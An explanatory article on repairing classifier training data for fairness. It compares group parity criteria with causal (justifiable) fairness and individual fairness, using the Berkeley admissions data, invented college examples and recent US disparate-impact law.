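# Causal fairness and individual fairness as alternatives to group parity in repairing training data for classifiers

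## What is data repair, and what does group parity ask of it?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories using a rule derived from past cases. For instance, it might sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those unlikely to. Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers in decisions about people. When the records of past cases contain discrimination, the rule can reproduce it. One remedy is data repair, in which an analyst adds, deletes, relabels or alters records before anyone trains a classifier on them.

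Most repairs aim at group parity, a family of criteria that require some rate, such as the share of applicants hired, to be equal across groups defined by a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that should not improperly influence a decision. One alternative is causal repair, in which a user names the attributes through which the protected attribute may influence the decision, and the repair removes its influence through the rest. The other is individual-fairness repair, which gives similar people the same label.

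### How a classifier inherits discrimination

Training data are usually a table with one row per person. Most columns hold attributes such as education or working hours, and one column holds the label, the recorded past outcome that the classifier must predict. A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the attributes with as few errors as possible. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the ideal rule, which predicts "favourable" for a combination of attributes if more than half of the people with that combination have a favourable label. Real data never contain enough people for every combination, so practical algorithms approximate this rule.

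Even the ideal rule is based only on the labels. Suppose managers hired 70% of the men with a certain CV and 40% of the women with the same CV. The rule that makes the fewest errors against those records accepts every such man and rejects every such woman, which widens the gap from 30 points in the records to 100 points in the predictions.

Deleting the column for sex often fails to prevent discrimination because other columns are proxies, meaning that they carry information about the protected attribute. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) cites zip codes, which predict race in the United States because of segregation, and keywords that reveal gender on a CV. It also describes Amazon's attempt, begun in 2014, to score job applicants with a system trained on ten years of its own recruiting data. By 2015 the team had found a marked preference for men. Amazon edited the system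 to ignore gender, but had no guarantee that the preference would not return through other attributes, and abandoned the project in 2017. *Classification* points out that many attributes that each correlate only slightly with sex, such as the entries in a browsing history, can together predict it well.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested how deleting the sex column affects the gap between a classifier's predictions for men and women. One of their datasets, Adult, describes 48,842 people from US census data by 14 attributes and labels whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between how often a decision tree predicted a high income for men and for women was 16.48 percentage points when the data included sex and 16.65 when it didn't. On Dutch census data, where the label was a prestigious occupation,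 deletion reduced the gap from 34.91 points to 17.92. Deletion can therefore roughly halve the gap or fail to reduce it, depending on what the remaining columns contain.

An analyst who wants more than deletion can intervene before training (pre-processing, which includes data repair), during training (in-processing) or after it (post-processing). Data repair leaves the learning algorithm alone, so the same repaired table can serve any algorithm, and its owner can publish it or pass it on. Some versions have a mathematical guarantee, because if the repaired attributes, taken together, carry no information about sex, no prediction computed from them alone can carry any. But according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), repairs often come without strong guarantees about how much accuracy the final classifier will lose. In-processing builds the fairness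 requirement into the training algorithm. This tends to give the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but the analyst needs access to the training process and must redo the work for each algorithm. Post-processing adjusts the predictions of a finished classifier, so it works even when nobody can retrain it. However, it commonly sets a different cutoff for each group, which many people find objectionable.

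### The parity criteria

Four criteria dominate the literature. In what follows, S is the protected attribute, Y is the label, O is the classifier's decision, and A is the set of admissible attributes, those through which the user allows the protected attribute to influence the decision. S ⊥ O means that S and O are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Conditional independence, written "S ⊥ O given A", means that S and O are independent once A is known.

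| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | As an independence |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people who receive the favourable decision | S ⊥ O |
| Conditional statistical parity | The same share, among people with the same admissible attributes | S ⊥ O given A |
| Equalized odds | The share accepted among people with a favourable label, and the share accepted among people with an unfavourable one | S ⊥ O given Y |
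| Predictive parity | The share with a favourable label among people accepted, and the same share among people rejected | S ⊥ Y given O |

Demographic parity can conflict with equalized odds and predictive parity. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have a favourable label, a classifier that copies the labels accepts 60 men and 40 women. It violates demographic parity but satisfies the other two criteria, because it makes no errors in either group. To satisfy demographic parity by accepting 50 of each with as few errors as possible, the classifier must reject 10 men with a favourable label and accept 10 women without one. This violates equalized odds, because the classifier accepts only 83% of the men with a favourable label but all of the women with one. It also violates predictive parity, because all of the accepted men have a favourable label but only 80% of the accepted women do.

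Some of this conflict is unavoidable. *Classification* proves that demographic parity and predictive parity cannot both hold whenever the distribution of labels differs between groups. Demographic parity between the sexes means that the decision carries no information about sex, and predictive parity means that the label carries none once the decision is known. Together, they imply that the label carries no information about sex, so the distribution of labels could not differ between the sexes.

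In data repair, the most important property of a fairness criterion is whether it assumes the labels are correct. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and noted that a perfect copy of the labels always satisfies it. This is sensible when the label records whether a borrower repaid, but when it records whether a manager chose to hire someone, a classifier could reproduce the manager's prejudice exactly and still satisfy the criterion. Demographic parity does not use the label, which is one reason it suits repairs that start from suspect records.

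It also has a rough counterpart in US employment practice. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) applies the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule" to datasets, counting a dataset as having disparate impact when the protected group's rate of favourable outcomes is 80% or less of the other group's. The labels in the example above would fail this test, since 40% is two thirds of 60%.

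### Four repairs that aim at parity

Kamiran and Calders illustrate two repairs with an invented dataset of ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, a gap of 40 percentage points in hiring rates.

Reweighing leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. Each record gets the weight

W(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s and Y = y),

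which is how common that combination of sex and label would be if the two were independent, divided by how common it actually is. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so under independence 30% would be hired women. Only 20% are, and each hired woman therefore gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, hired men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. Add up the weights and each sex now has three hires out of five.

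Relabelling, also called massaging, changes the labels themselves. The analyst first trains a model to score each applicant's chance of a favourable label. The analyst then changes the labels of the highest-scoring rejected women to "hired" and those of the same number of lowest-scoring hired men to "rejected", so the total number of hires stays the same. In this example, one swap is enough. A rejected woman with a score of 40% becomes "hired", a hired man with a score of 69% becomes "rejected", and each sex again has three hires out of five. The analyst chooses people near the borderline because changing their labels should reduce accuracy the least.

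The disparate impact remover of Feldman and colleagues changes the attributes but not the labels. For a numerical attribute such as a test score, it finds each person's rank within their group and replaces their score with the one at the same rank in a common "median" distribution. In their invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both end up with 625. People keep their order within each group, but their group can no longer be inferred from the score. Users who want to keep more accuracy can choose a setting between 0 and 1 that moves the scores only part of the way. The method needs attributes with a natural order, and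 it repairs them one at a time, so groups can still differ in how their attributes combine.

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, treat repair as an optimization problem. Their method replaces each person's attributes and label at random, with probabilities that depend on the original record. It picks those probabilities so that the new data stay as close as possible, as a whole, to the distribution of the old data, subject to two limits:

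- In each group, the rate of favourable labels must lie within a set tolerance of a target rate.
- For each kind of person, the expected size of the change must stay under a cap.

Without the cap, the program could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. This would give perfect parity and leave the overall distribution unchanged, but it would discard everything known about each individual. The cap is meant to ensure a degree of individual fairness. A practical drawback of the method is that new applicants' records must go through the same transformation before the classifier uses them.

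They tested the method on Adult and on COMPAS, the other dataset used throughout this field. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), journalists at ProPublica collected records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had been arrested in 2013 or 2014 and scored by the COMPAS risk-assessment system, and tracked their later arrests to the end of March 2016. The usual task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years, with race as the protected attribute. The favourable prediction is that the person will not reoffend.

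Reweighing is the repair that appears most often in recent work. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) call it widely used and warn that it implicitly enforces demographic parity, even when analysts use it to equalize error rates. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies it to models that predict whether patients will stay in medication treatment for opioid addiction, and *FairReweighing* (2025) extends it to models that predict a number instead of a category. The disparate impact remover and optimized pre-processing now serve mainly as standard baselines. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) include both in their benchmark alongside reweighing in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests reweighing and the remover on artificial records generated under a privacy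 guarantee. Thandri and Pradhan (2025) propose a successor to massaging in *Label Flipping for Group Fairness*. They object that massaging serves only demographic parity, and instead estimate how much each label flip would change whichever parity measure the user has chosen.

### Causal graphs and interventions

All four parity criteria compare observed rates, which do not show how a gap between groups arose. A causal graph represents those causes in a diagram with one node per attribute, an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and no cycles.

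Salimi and colleagues use university admissions as their example, and the same graph fits a firm that hires for several departments. Sex influences which department an applicant chooses and which hobbies appear on the CV. Hobbies also influence the choice of department. The hiring manager sees the department and the hobbies, but not the applicant's sex. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows forwards, and here three of them lead from sex to the decision:

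- sex → department → decision
- sex → hobbies → decision
- sex → hobbies → department → decision

An intervention sets an attribute to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. For example, do(department = engineering) means sending every applicant to engineering, whatever they would have chosen. In the graph, this removes the arrows into "department" and leaves everything else in place. The result generally differs from what we observe among applicants who chose engineering themselves.

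An invented example shows the difference between observing and intervening. Suppose half of all applicants list a technical hobby, but 80% of those who choose engineering do. The engineering manager hires 50% of applicants with such a hobby and 25% of those without. Among people who chose engineering, the hiring rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%. If everyone had to apply to engineering, only half would have the hobby, and the rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 37.5%. The manager follows the same rule in both cases, so the rates differ only because the applicants do. For an attribute with no arrows into it, like sex in this graph, observing and intervening give the same answer.

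The graph also implies conditional independences. Every route from sex to the decision runs through department or hobbies, so once both are known, sex adds no information about the decision. Knowing only the department does not make the decision independent of sex, because hobbies still carry information about sex.

Looking only within a department can also mislead. Suppose men and women had the same hobbies overall, but women applied to engineering only if they had a technical hobby, while men applied regardless. Hobbies would then differ by sex among engineering applicants, purely because both sex and hobbies affect who applies. Statisticians call an attribute with two arrows pointing into it a collider, and conditioning on a collider can create an association between its causes.

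Inferring a graph from data is less safe, because two attributes can look independent when effects along different paths cancel out. Ruling out such coincidences takes an extra assumption, called faithfulness.

An employer might be able to defend the influence of sex that runs through the choice of department, but not the part that runs directly from hobbies to the decision. Demographic parity combines all three paths into a single gap. Conditional statistical parity can compare applicants within a department, but it only observes who applied there and does not intervene on their choice.

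## When does group parity give the wrong verdict?

The best-known misleading gap comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, its graduate departments admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) cites these figures against demographic parity. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* lists 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, so a gap of nearly 10 points is far too large to be chance.

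However, each department made its own decisions, and the gap looks different when the departments are examined separately. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) lists the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
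| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the other two at a rate 3 or 4 points lower. The overall gap comes from where people applied. Departments A and B accepted most of their applicants, and just over half of the men applied to them, but only 7% of the women did. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups can shrink, vanish or reverse within subgroups.

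To remove the effect of these choices, Freedman and colleagues averaged the departments' rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. The result is 39% for men and 43% for women. Department A, with 108 female applicants, accounts for almost all of that difference. Without it, the same calculation gives about 33% for each sex.

A repair that aims at demographic parity would ignore the departmental figures. To equalize the campus-wide admission rates, massaging would relabel about 280 rejected women as admitted and the same number of admitted men as rejected, although the departments show little sign of having favoured men. This doesn't settle whether the university was blameless, since someone could still ask why women ended up in the crowded fields, or why Berkeley offered so few places there. The departmental figures justify the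 gap only if the choice of department is an admissible attribute.

### Two invented colleges

Admissions at Berkeley violated demographic parity, although no department was clearly at fault. Parity can also hold while every department discriminates. Salimi and colleagues invented two colleges, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants, to show how both demographic parity and the department-by-department comparison can mislead.

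| | College I, men | College I, women | College II, men | College II, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Department B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 90 (44%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Whole college | 32% | 32% | 50% | 50% |

Both departments in College I select on hobbies. In the simplest version of the example, hobbies match sex exactly, so selecting on hobbies is equivalent to selecting on sex. Department A prefers men and department B prefers women, yet the college as a whole satisfies demographic parity.

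This requires a particular pattern of applications. If a share m of the men apply to A, the college admits 0.8m + 0.2(1 − m) of its men, which equals 0.32 only when m = 0.2. If a share w of the women apply to A, the equation is 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.32, so w = 0.8. Four in five applicants of each sex therefore apply to the department that rejects most applicants of their sex. If 30% of the men applied to A, the men's overall admission rate would rise to 38%, and the college would appear to favour men even though department B would still favour women.

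Group parity can also give the wrong verdict when men and women apply to each department at the same rate. In another of their examples, half of each sex applies to each department, and half of the applicants are qualified, regardless of sex or department. Department A admits every qualified man who applies and nobody else, and department B does the same for women. A quarter of each sex gets in, so demographic parity holds exactly.

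In College II, half of the applicants of each sex are qualified, and the departments admit all of the qualified applicants and no one else. Men and women differ only in where they apply. Of the 50 qualified women, 40 apply to A and 10 to B, while 10 of the unqualified women apply to A and 40 to B. Of the 50 qualified men, 10 apply to A and 40 to B, while all 50 unqualified men apply to B. Comparing admission rates within departments, which seems to be the lesson of the Berkeley case, shows a gap of at least 20 percentage points against women in both.

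The gap appears because department is a collider here: both sex and qualifications influence which one a person chooses. Among all applicants, sex carries no information about qualifications. Among B's applicants it does, since 44% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. In the graph, conditioning on department creates an association along the route

sex → department ← qualifications → decision,

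which carries none when we leave department alone.

An intervention on department avoids the problem because it assigns people to a department regardless of their qualifications. If College II sent everyone to Department A, A would admit half of the men and half of the women. If College I did so, A would admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Justifiable fairness, the criterion Salimi and colleagues propose, relies on such comparisons and classifies both colleges correctly.

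The counts in College II's table could equally come from two departments that prefer men, in a college where women happen to apply to the one that is easier to get into. We know otherwise only because College II is an invented example with stated admission rules. Similarly, the conclusion that Berkeley's departments did not discriminate against women assumes that the men and women who applied to a given department were about equally qualified.

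### Parity with the wrong people

Demographic parity constrains how many people in each group receive the favourable decision, but not which ones. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) based their objections to demographic parity on this in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which proposed individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly.

The strongest example in "Fairness Through Awareness" is an employer who deliberately picks unqualified members of a group, at the rate parity requires, and later cites their poor performance as a reason to exclude the group. The paper also describes a milder version, in which firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the best ones. The danger for data repair is that the records of such hires become the next training data.

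Group parity can approve an unfair selection even when no one acts in bad faith. Suppose one community steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while another does the opposite. A firm that recruits finance students at equal rates from both satisfies parity, but it gets the less talented students from the first community and the most talented from the second. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, because a finance degree signals different levels of talent in the two communities.

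Parity for a group also doesn't guarantee parity for its subsets. An advertiser could show an ad to equal shares of two groups while choosing people likely to want the product in one group and people unlikely to want it in the other. Exposure would be equal, but almost all the responses would come from the first group.

These hypothetical cases show what the criterion permits, not how often it happens. Massaging is less exposed to the problem than some other repairs because it promotes the rejected women with the highest scores, though it could still promote unqualified women if the scores are inaccurate. Equalized odds would rule out the employer who hires unqualified people from one group and qualified people from the other, if the labels record qualifications correctly.

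### Why the criteria cannot all hold

Combining criteria runs into a mathematical obstacle. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, so that in every group it accepts a share t of the people with a favourable label and a share f of the people with an unfavourable one. Let p be the group's base rate, meaning the share of its members with a favourable label, and suppose that p is neither 0 nor 1. Among the people accepted, the ratio of favourable to unfavourable labels is

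(t / f) × p / (1 − p),

and among the people rejected it is

((1 − t) / (1 − f)) × p / (1 − p).

Predictive parity requires each of these ratios to be the same in both groups. But t and f are already the same in both groups, so if the base rates differ, the ratios differ too, unless the factor in front is zero or infinite. Among people accepted, the factor is zero or infinite only if t = 0 or f = 0. Among people rejected, it is zero or infinite only if t = 1 or f = 1. Only a classifier that makes no errors (t = 1, f = 0) or one that gets every case wrong (t = 0, f = 1) meets both conditions.

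For example, if the base rate is 60% for men and 40% for women, and t is 80% and f is 20%, the classifier accepts 56 of 100 men, of whom 48 (86%) have a favourable label. It accepts 44 of 100 women, of whom 32 (73%) have a favourable label.

Some authors require predictive parity only among the people accepted. This allows a further exception for any classifier that accepts nobody with an unfavourable label, no matter how many people with a favourable label it rejects. Chouldechova (2017) proved a version of the result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a study of risk scores such as COMPAS.

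When groups have different base rates, no useful classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. A group's acceptance rate is f + (t − f)p, where p is its base rate and t and f are the true and false positive rates. Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same for every group, so acceptance rates can be equal only if t = f. Such a classifier accepts people with favourable and unfavourable labels equally often, so it cannot predict the label. When base rates differ, failing one of these criteria is therefore not by itself evidence of discrimination.

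### What parity has in its favour

All these cases are stronger arguments against defining fairness as parity than against using parity as a warning sign. Checking demographic parity requires only two columns of data, the decision and the protected attribute, so an outsider can audit a firm without seeing its model. Nobody has to draw a causal graph or decide which people are similar, and an interested party could use either choice to bias the result. For example, a college that selected on hobbies could declare hobbies admissible.

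Demographic parity also doesn't rely on the labels. The impossibility result doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, but "perfect" here only means that its predictions match the records. If prejudiced managers made those records, the classifier reproduces their prejudice in full while satisfying both equalized odds and predictive parity, but checking demographic parity would reveal the gap between groups.

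An audit requires somebody to record the protected attribute, and in the United States this is becoming less certain. Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has required larger employers to report the make-up of their workforce each year. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The EEOC's chair argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The reports cover employees but not applicants, so hiring rates have to come from an employer's own records. The EEOC also plans to drop the rule that makes employers keep those records by race, sex and ethnicity, according to the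 National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

### Disparate-impact law

US employment law has long treated a gap in outcomes as a reason to demand an explanation. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits such practices even when the employer does not intend to discriminate, a rule known as disparate-impact liability.

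The 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Agencies treat it as a rule of thumb. A gap too small to break the rule can still count as evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on few people. Women's admission rate at Berkeley was 78% of men's, so an employer with the same figures would have fallen just below the 80% threshold.

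Falling short does not decide a case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps that have applied since Congress amended the law in 1991:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
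3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

The business-necessity defence functions partly like an admissible attribute, since it lets an employer justify a gap by what produces it. The focus on particular practices also helps prevent the error in College I. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result did not excuse an employer's use of a test that disproportionately screened out Black candidates.

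The law also limits what anyone may do to achieve parity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Court ruled that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The 1991 amendments separately forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. The disparate impact remover makes this kind of adjustment, though it is unclear whether the ban covers scores altered only to train a classifier.

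Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025. According to the advocacy group NCLC, an executive order that month directed them to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC told its field offices to close all disparate impact investigations by the end of September 2025. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the equivalent test from its rules, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

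On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they make employers liable for effects alone and push them towards decisions based on race. In its view, tests and other selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and only practices with no plausible link to the job can create liability. Almost any attribute an employer uses would then be admissible by default. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also argue that the Supreme Court has long treated disparate-impact liability as compatible with the ban on intentional discrimination.

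The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretation of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. It sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but appears not to have published a final rule by early December. Rescission would remove the agency's method for proving business necessity but, as the National Law Review points out, would leave the statute intact, including the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defence. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue, and a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

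## How can a user say which attributes may influence a decision?

Admission records like Berkeley's cannot show whether the choice of department is an admissible attribute. Under justifiable fairness, the criterion of Salimi and colleagues, the user decides which attributes are admissible. The criterion then tests whether the protected attribute influences the decision in a way the user has not allowed.

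### Sorting the attributes

The user names the protected attribute and lists the admissible ones. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an experimental comparison of fair classifiers, points out that every other attribute then counts as inadmissible. For the Adult income data, Salimi and colleagues chose sex as the protected attribute. They included working hours, occupation, age and education among the admissible attributes and treated marital status as inadmissible. For the experiment, they accepted as fair the influence that sex has on income through education and occupation.

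*Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes the choice of admissible attributes as an expression of social norms and values. The choice can depend on the job. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) give the example of a physical fitness test, which is reasonable for a construction firm to use but not for an accounting firm. People can also disagree about a single dataset. *Causal Humility* (2026) lists education, occupation and marital status among the attributes in Adult whose meaning depends on one's account of society. Someone who believes that schools and employers steer women away from well-paid occupations could call occupation inadmissible, and would then find more discrimination in the same records.

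### Holding attributes fixed

Justifiable fairness is built on a simpler notion, K-fairness. Let K be any set of attributes that excludes the protected attribute S and the decision O. A decision procedure is K-fair if, for every possible decision o and every combination of values k,

Pr(O = o | do(K = k, S = 0)) = Pr(O = o | do(K = k, S = 1)).

The formula compares two imagined experiments. In both, everyone receives the values k for the attributes in K, whatever values they would otherwise have had. Everyone belongs to group 0 in the first experiment and to group 1 in the second. The formula requires each possible decision to be equally likely in both.

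In the earlier example, department A admits exactly the qualified men and department B exactly the qualified women. If K is empty, the experiments change only sex. The admission rate is 1/4 whether we make everyone a man or everyone a woman, because half apply to the department that accepts their sex and half of those are qualified, so the college passes. If K contains the department and we send everyone to A, the rate is 1/2 for men and 0 for women, so the college fails.

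Salimi and colleagues call a procedure interventionally fair if it is K-fair for every set K, including the empty one. This is too strict for most purposes. If sex influences where people apply and some departments are more selective than others, as at Berkeley, changing everyone's sex changes the overall admission rate even if every department ignores sex.

Justifiable fairness relaxes interventional fairness. A procedure is justifiably fair if it is K-fair for every set K that contains all the admissible attributes, with or without others. If the user lists no admissible attributes, the two definitions are the same.

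The larger sets matter because effects can cancel out. If the user listed no admissible attributes for the college with two biased departments, a test that held only the admissible attributes fixed would hold nothing fixed, and the college would pass. Adding the department to K exposes the discrimination.

Allowing more attributes can make predictions more accurate, but it also requires more comparisons between groups. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026), which enforces interventional criteria when the causal graph is only partly known, includes a test with three admissible attributes of two values each. The values can combine in eight ways, and the groups' decisions have to match for each combination.

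### The path theorem

Salimi and colleagues prove that a procedure is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute S to the decision O passes through an admissible attribute. Intervening on a set K that contains all the admissible attributes cuts every arrow into the attributes in K. This breaks every directed path from S to O, so changing S can no longer affect O.

In the hiring graph with departments and hobbies, suppose only the department is admissible. The paths sex → department → decision and sex → hobbies → department → decision are both acceptable, because one admissible attribute anywhere on a path is enough. The path sex → hobbies → decision contains no admissible attribute, so the theorem does not show that the firm is fair.

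To conclude that the firm is unfair, we need the converse of the theorem, which relies on faithfulness. Suppose some path contains no admissible attribute, and take the shortest such path. Let K be all the attributes not on this path, which includes every admissible one. Holding K fixed leaves this path as the only route from S to O. Faithfulness then guarantees that S affects O along it, so K-fairness fails.

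Without the faithfulness assumption, the path could exist but carry no effect. Suppose sex influences whether applicants list football or dancing, but not whether they list chess, and the manager cares only about chess. Arrows run from sex to hobbies and from hobbies to the decision, but sex has no effect on who gets hired.

### A condition that needs no graph

Few users have a complete causal graph, so Salimi and colleagues derive a condition that anyone can check in the training data. It assumes a reasonable classifier, meaning one that gives a favourable decision about as often as the training data contain a favourable label, for each combination of inputs x:

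Pr(O = 1 | X = x) ≈ Pr(Y = 1 | X = x).

Write I for the inadmissible attributes and A for the admissible ones. The condition is

Y ⊥ (S, I) given A.

In other words, among people with the same admissible attributes, the protected and inadmissible attributes carry no information about the label. Justifiable fairness follows in three steps:

1. Among people with admissible attributes a, the rate of favourable labels is the same whatever their sex and inadmissible attributes.
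2. A reasonable classifier reproduces these rates, so its decision depends only on a.
3. If an intervention fixes A at a, the chance of each decision is fixed too. Changing S cannot alter it, whether or not we also fix other attributes.

Step 2 assumes that nobody can compute the admissible attributes exactly from the other columns. Otherwise, a classifier could make the same decisions using the protected attribute. Salimi and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the decision has a unique Markov boundary, the smallest set of attributes that makes the decision independent of the rest. They prove, without relying on faithfulness, that a procedure is justifiably fair if that boundary contains only admissible attributes.

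If only the department is admissible, the engineering manager who prefers applicants with a technical hobby violates the condition, because the hobby still predicts the label within engineering.

The classifier must also receive all the admissible attributes. Suppose that, within each department, hobbies are unrelated to who was hired, but chess players mostly apply to a department that hires most of its applicants. A classifier given hobbies but not departments will learn to favour chess players. Sex then influences its decisions through hobbies, even though the records satisfied the condition.

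### Attributes that sex does not affect

The condition guarantees justifiable fairness, but it also rejects some data that lead to justifiably fair decisions. In College II, for example, both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants. The only path from sex to the decision runs through the department, so the college is justifiably fair if the department is admissible. However, a user who lists only the department as admissible makes qualifications inadmissible by default. The condition then requires qualifications to carry no information about admission within a department, even though they determine it completely.

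Enforcing the condition would do harm here. Department A admitted 50 of its 60 applicants and department B admitted 50 of its 140. If a repair keeps these overall rates but removes the influence of qualifications, every applicant to A has an 83% chance of a favourable label and every applicant to B a 36% chance. A classifier that predicts the more common label in each department would accept everyone who applied to A and reject everyone who applied to B. It would admit 10 unqualified women and turn away 50 qualified people. The admission rate would stay at 50% for women but fall from 50% to 10% for men. These decisions would still be justifiably fair, because sex influences them only through the choice of department.

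The condition is also too strict when sex affects an attribute only through an admissible attribute. If each department sets its own entrance test, the path sex → department → test score → decision is acceptable, but the condition would still remove the influence of the score.

The user could avoid both problems by listing qualifications and test scores as admissible. This stretches the term, since "admissible" was meant for attributes through which sex may influence the decision, and sex doesn't influence qualifications at all. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025), a method for repairing data without a known graph, has a separate category instead. It divides the columns into protected, inadmissible, admissible and additional attributes, plus the label. Additional attributes (W) have no bearing on the protected attribute. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026)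 uses the same division and describes additional attributes as neither sensitive nor causally relevant to fairness.

Zheng and colleagues show that any reasonable classifier is justifiably fair if every arrow into the label comes from an admissible or additional attribute. The corresponding condition in the data is

Y ⊥ (S, I) given (A, W).

When qualifications are added as an attribute, College II satisfies the criterion without any repair, because admission doesn't depend on sex once we know an applicant's department and qualifications. The college with two biased departments still fails, because its department A admits all of the qualified men and none of the qualified women.

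Calling an attribute additional requires some causal knowledge. If sex affects an attribute the user has called additional, and no admissible attribute lies on the path, discrimination can continue through it. Data can help catch such mistakes. In College II, equal shares of men and women are qualified, as we would expect if sex has no effect on qualifications, but equal shares could also result from two effects that cancel out.

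### Three other ways to specify fair influence

Three papers from 2017 proposed causal criteria that require different input from the user. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label attributes as acceptable or suspect. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with a version of that person from another group. Nabi and Shpitser label whole causal paths rather than individual attributes.

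| Criterion | What the user names | Causal knowledge needed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiable fairness | Admissible attributes | None for the condition in the data, beyond the sorting | Groups, with attributes held fixed |
| No unresolved discrimination | Resolving variables | The causal graph | Nothing numerical; it inspects paths |
| No proxy discrimination | Proxies | The graph, and equations to remove the effect | Groups with different proxy values |
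| Counterfactual fairness | The protected attribute | A model that includes unobserved factors | A person with their counterfactual self |
| Path-specific fairness | Disallowed paths and a tolerance | The graph, and assumptions that make the effect measurable | Usually group averages |

A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the user accepts, so it is close to an admissible attribute. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path leads from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic's viewpoint, because it treats every path from the protected attribute to the decision as suspect unless the user has accepted a variable on it. Requiring no unresolved discrimination is a causal counterpart of demographic parity when there are no resolving variables,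 and of equalized odds when the true label is the only resolving variable.

They also prove that observed data alone cannot always reveal unresolved discrimination. They construct two graphs that produce identical data, although the best predictor discriminates in only one of them. In the construction, one attribute always equals the sum of the protected attribute and another, an exact relationship of the kind that faithfulness rules out.

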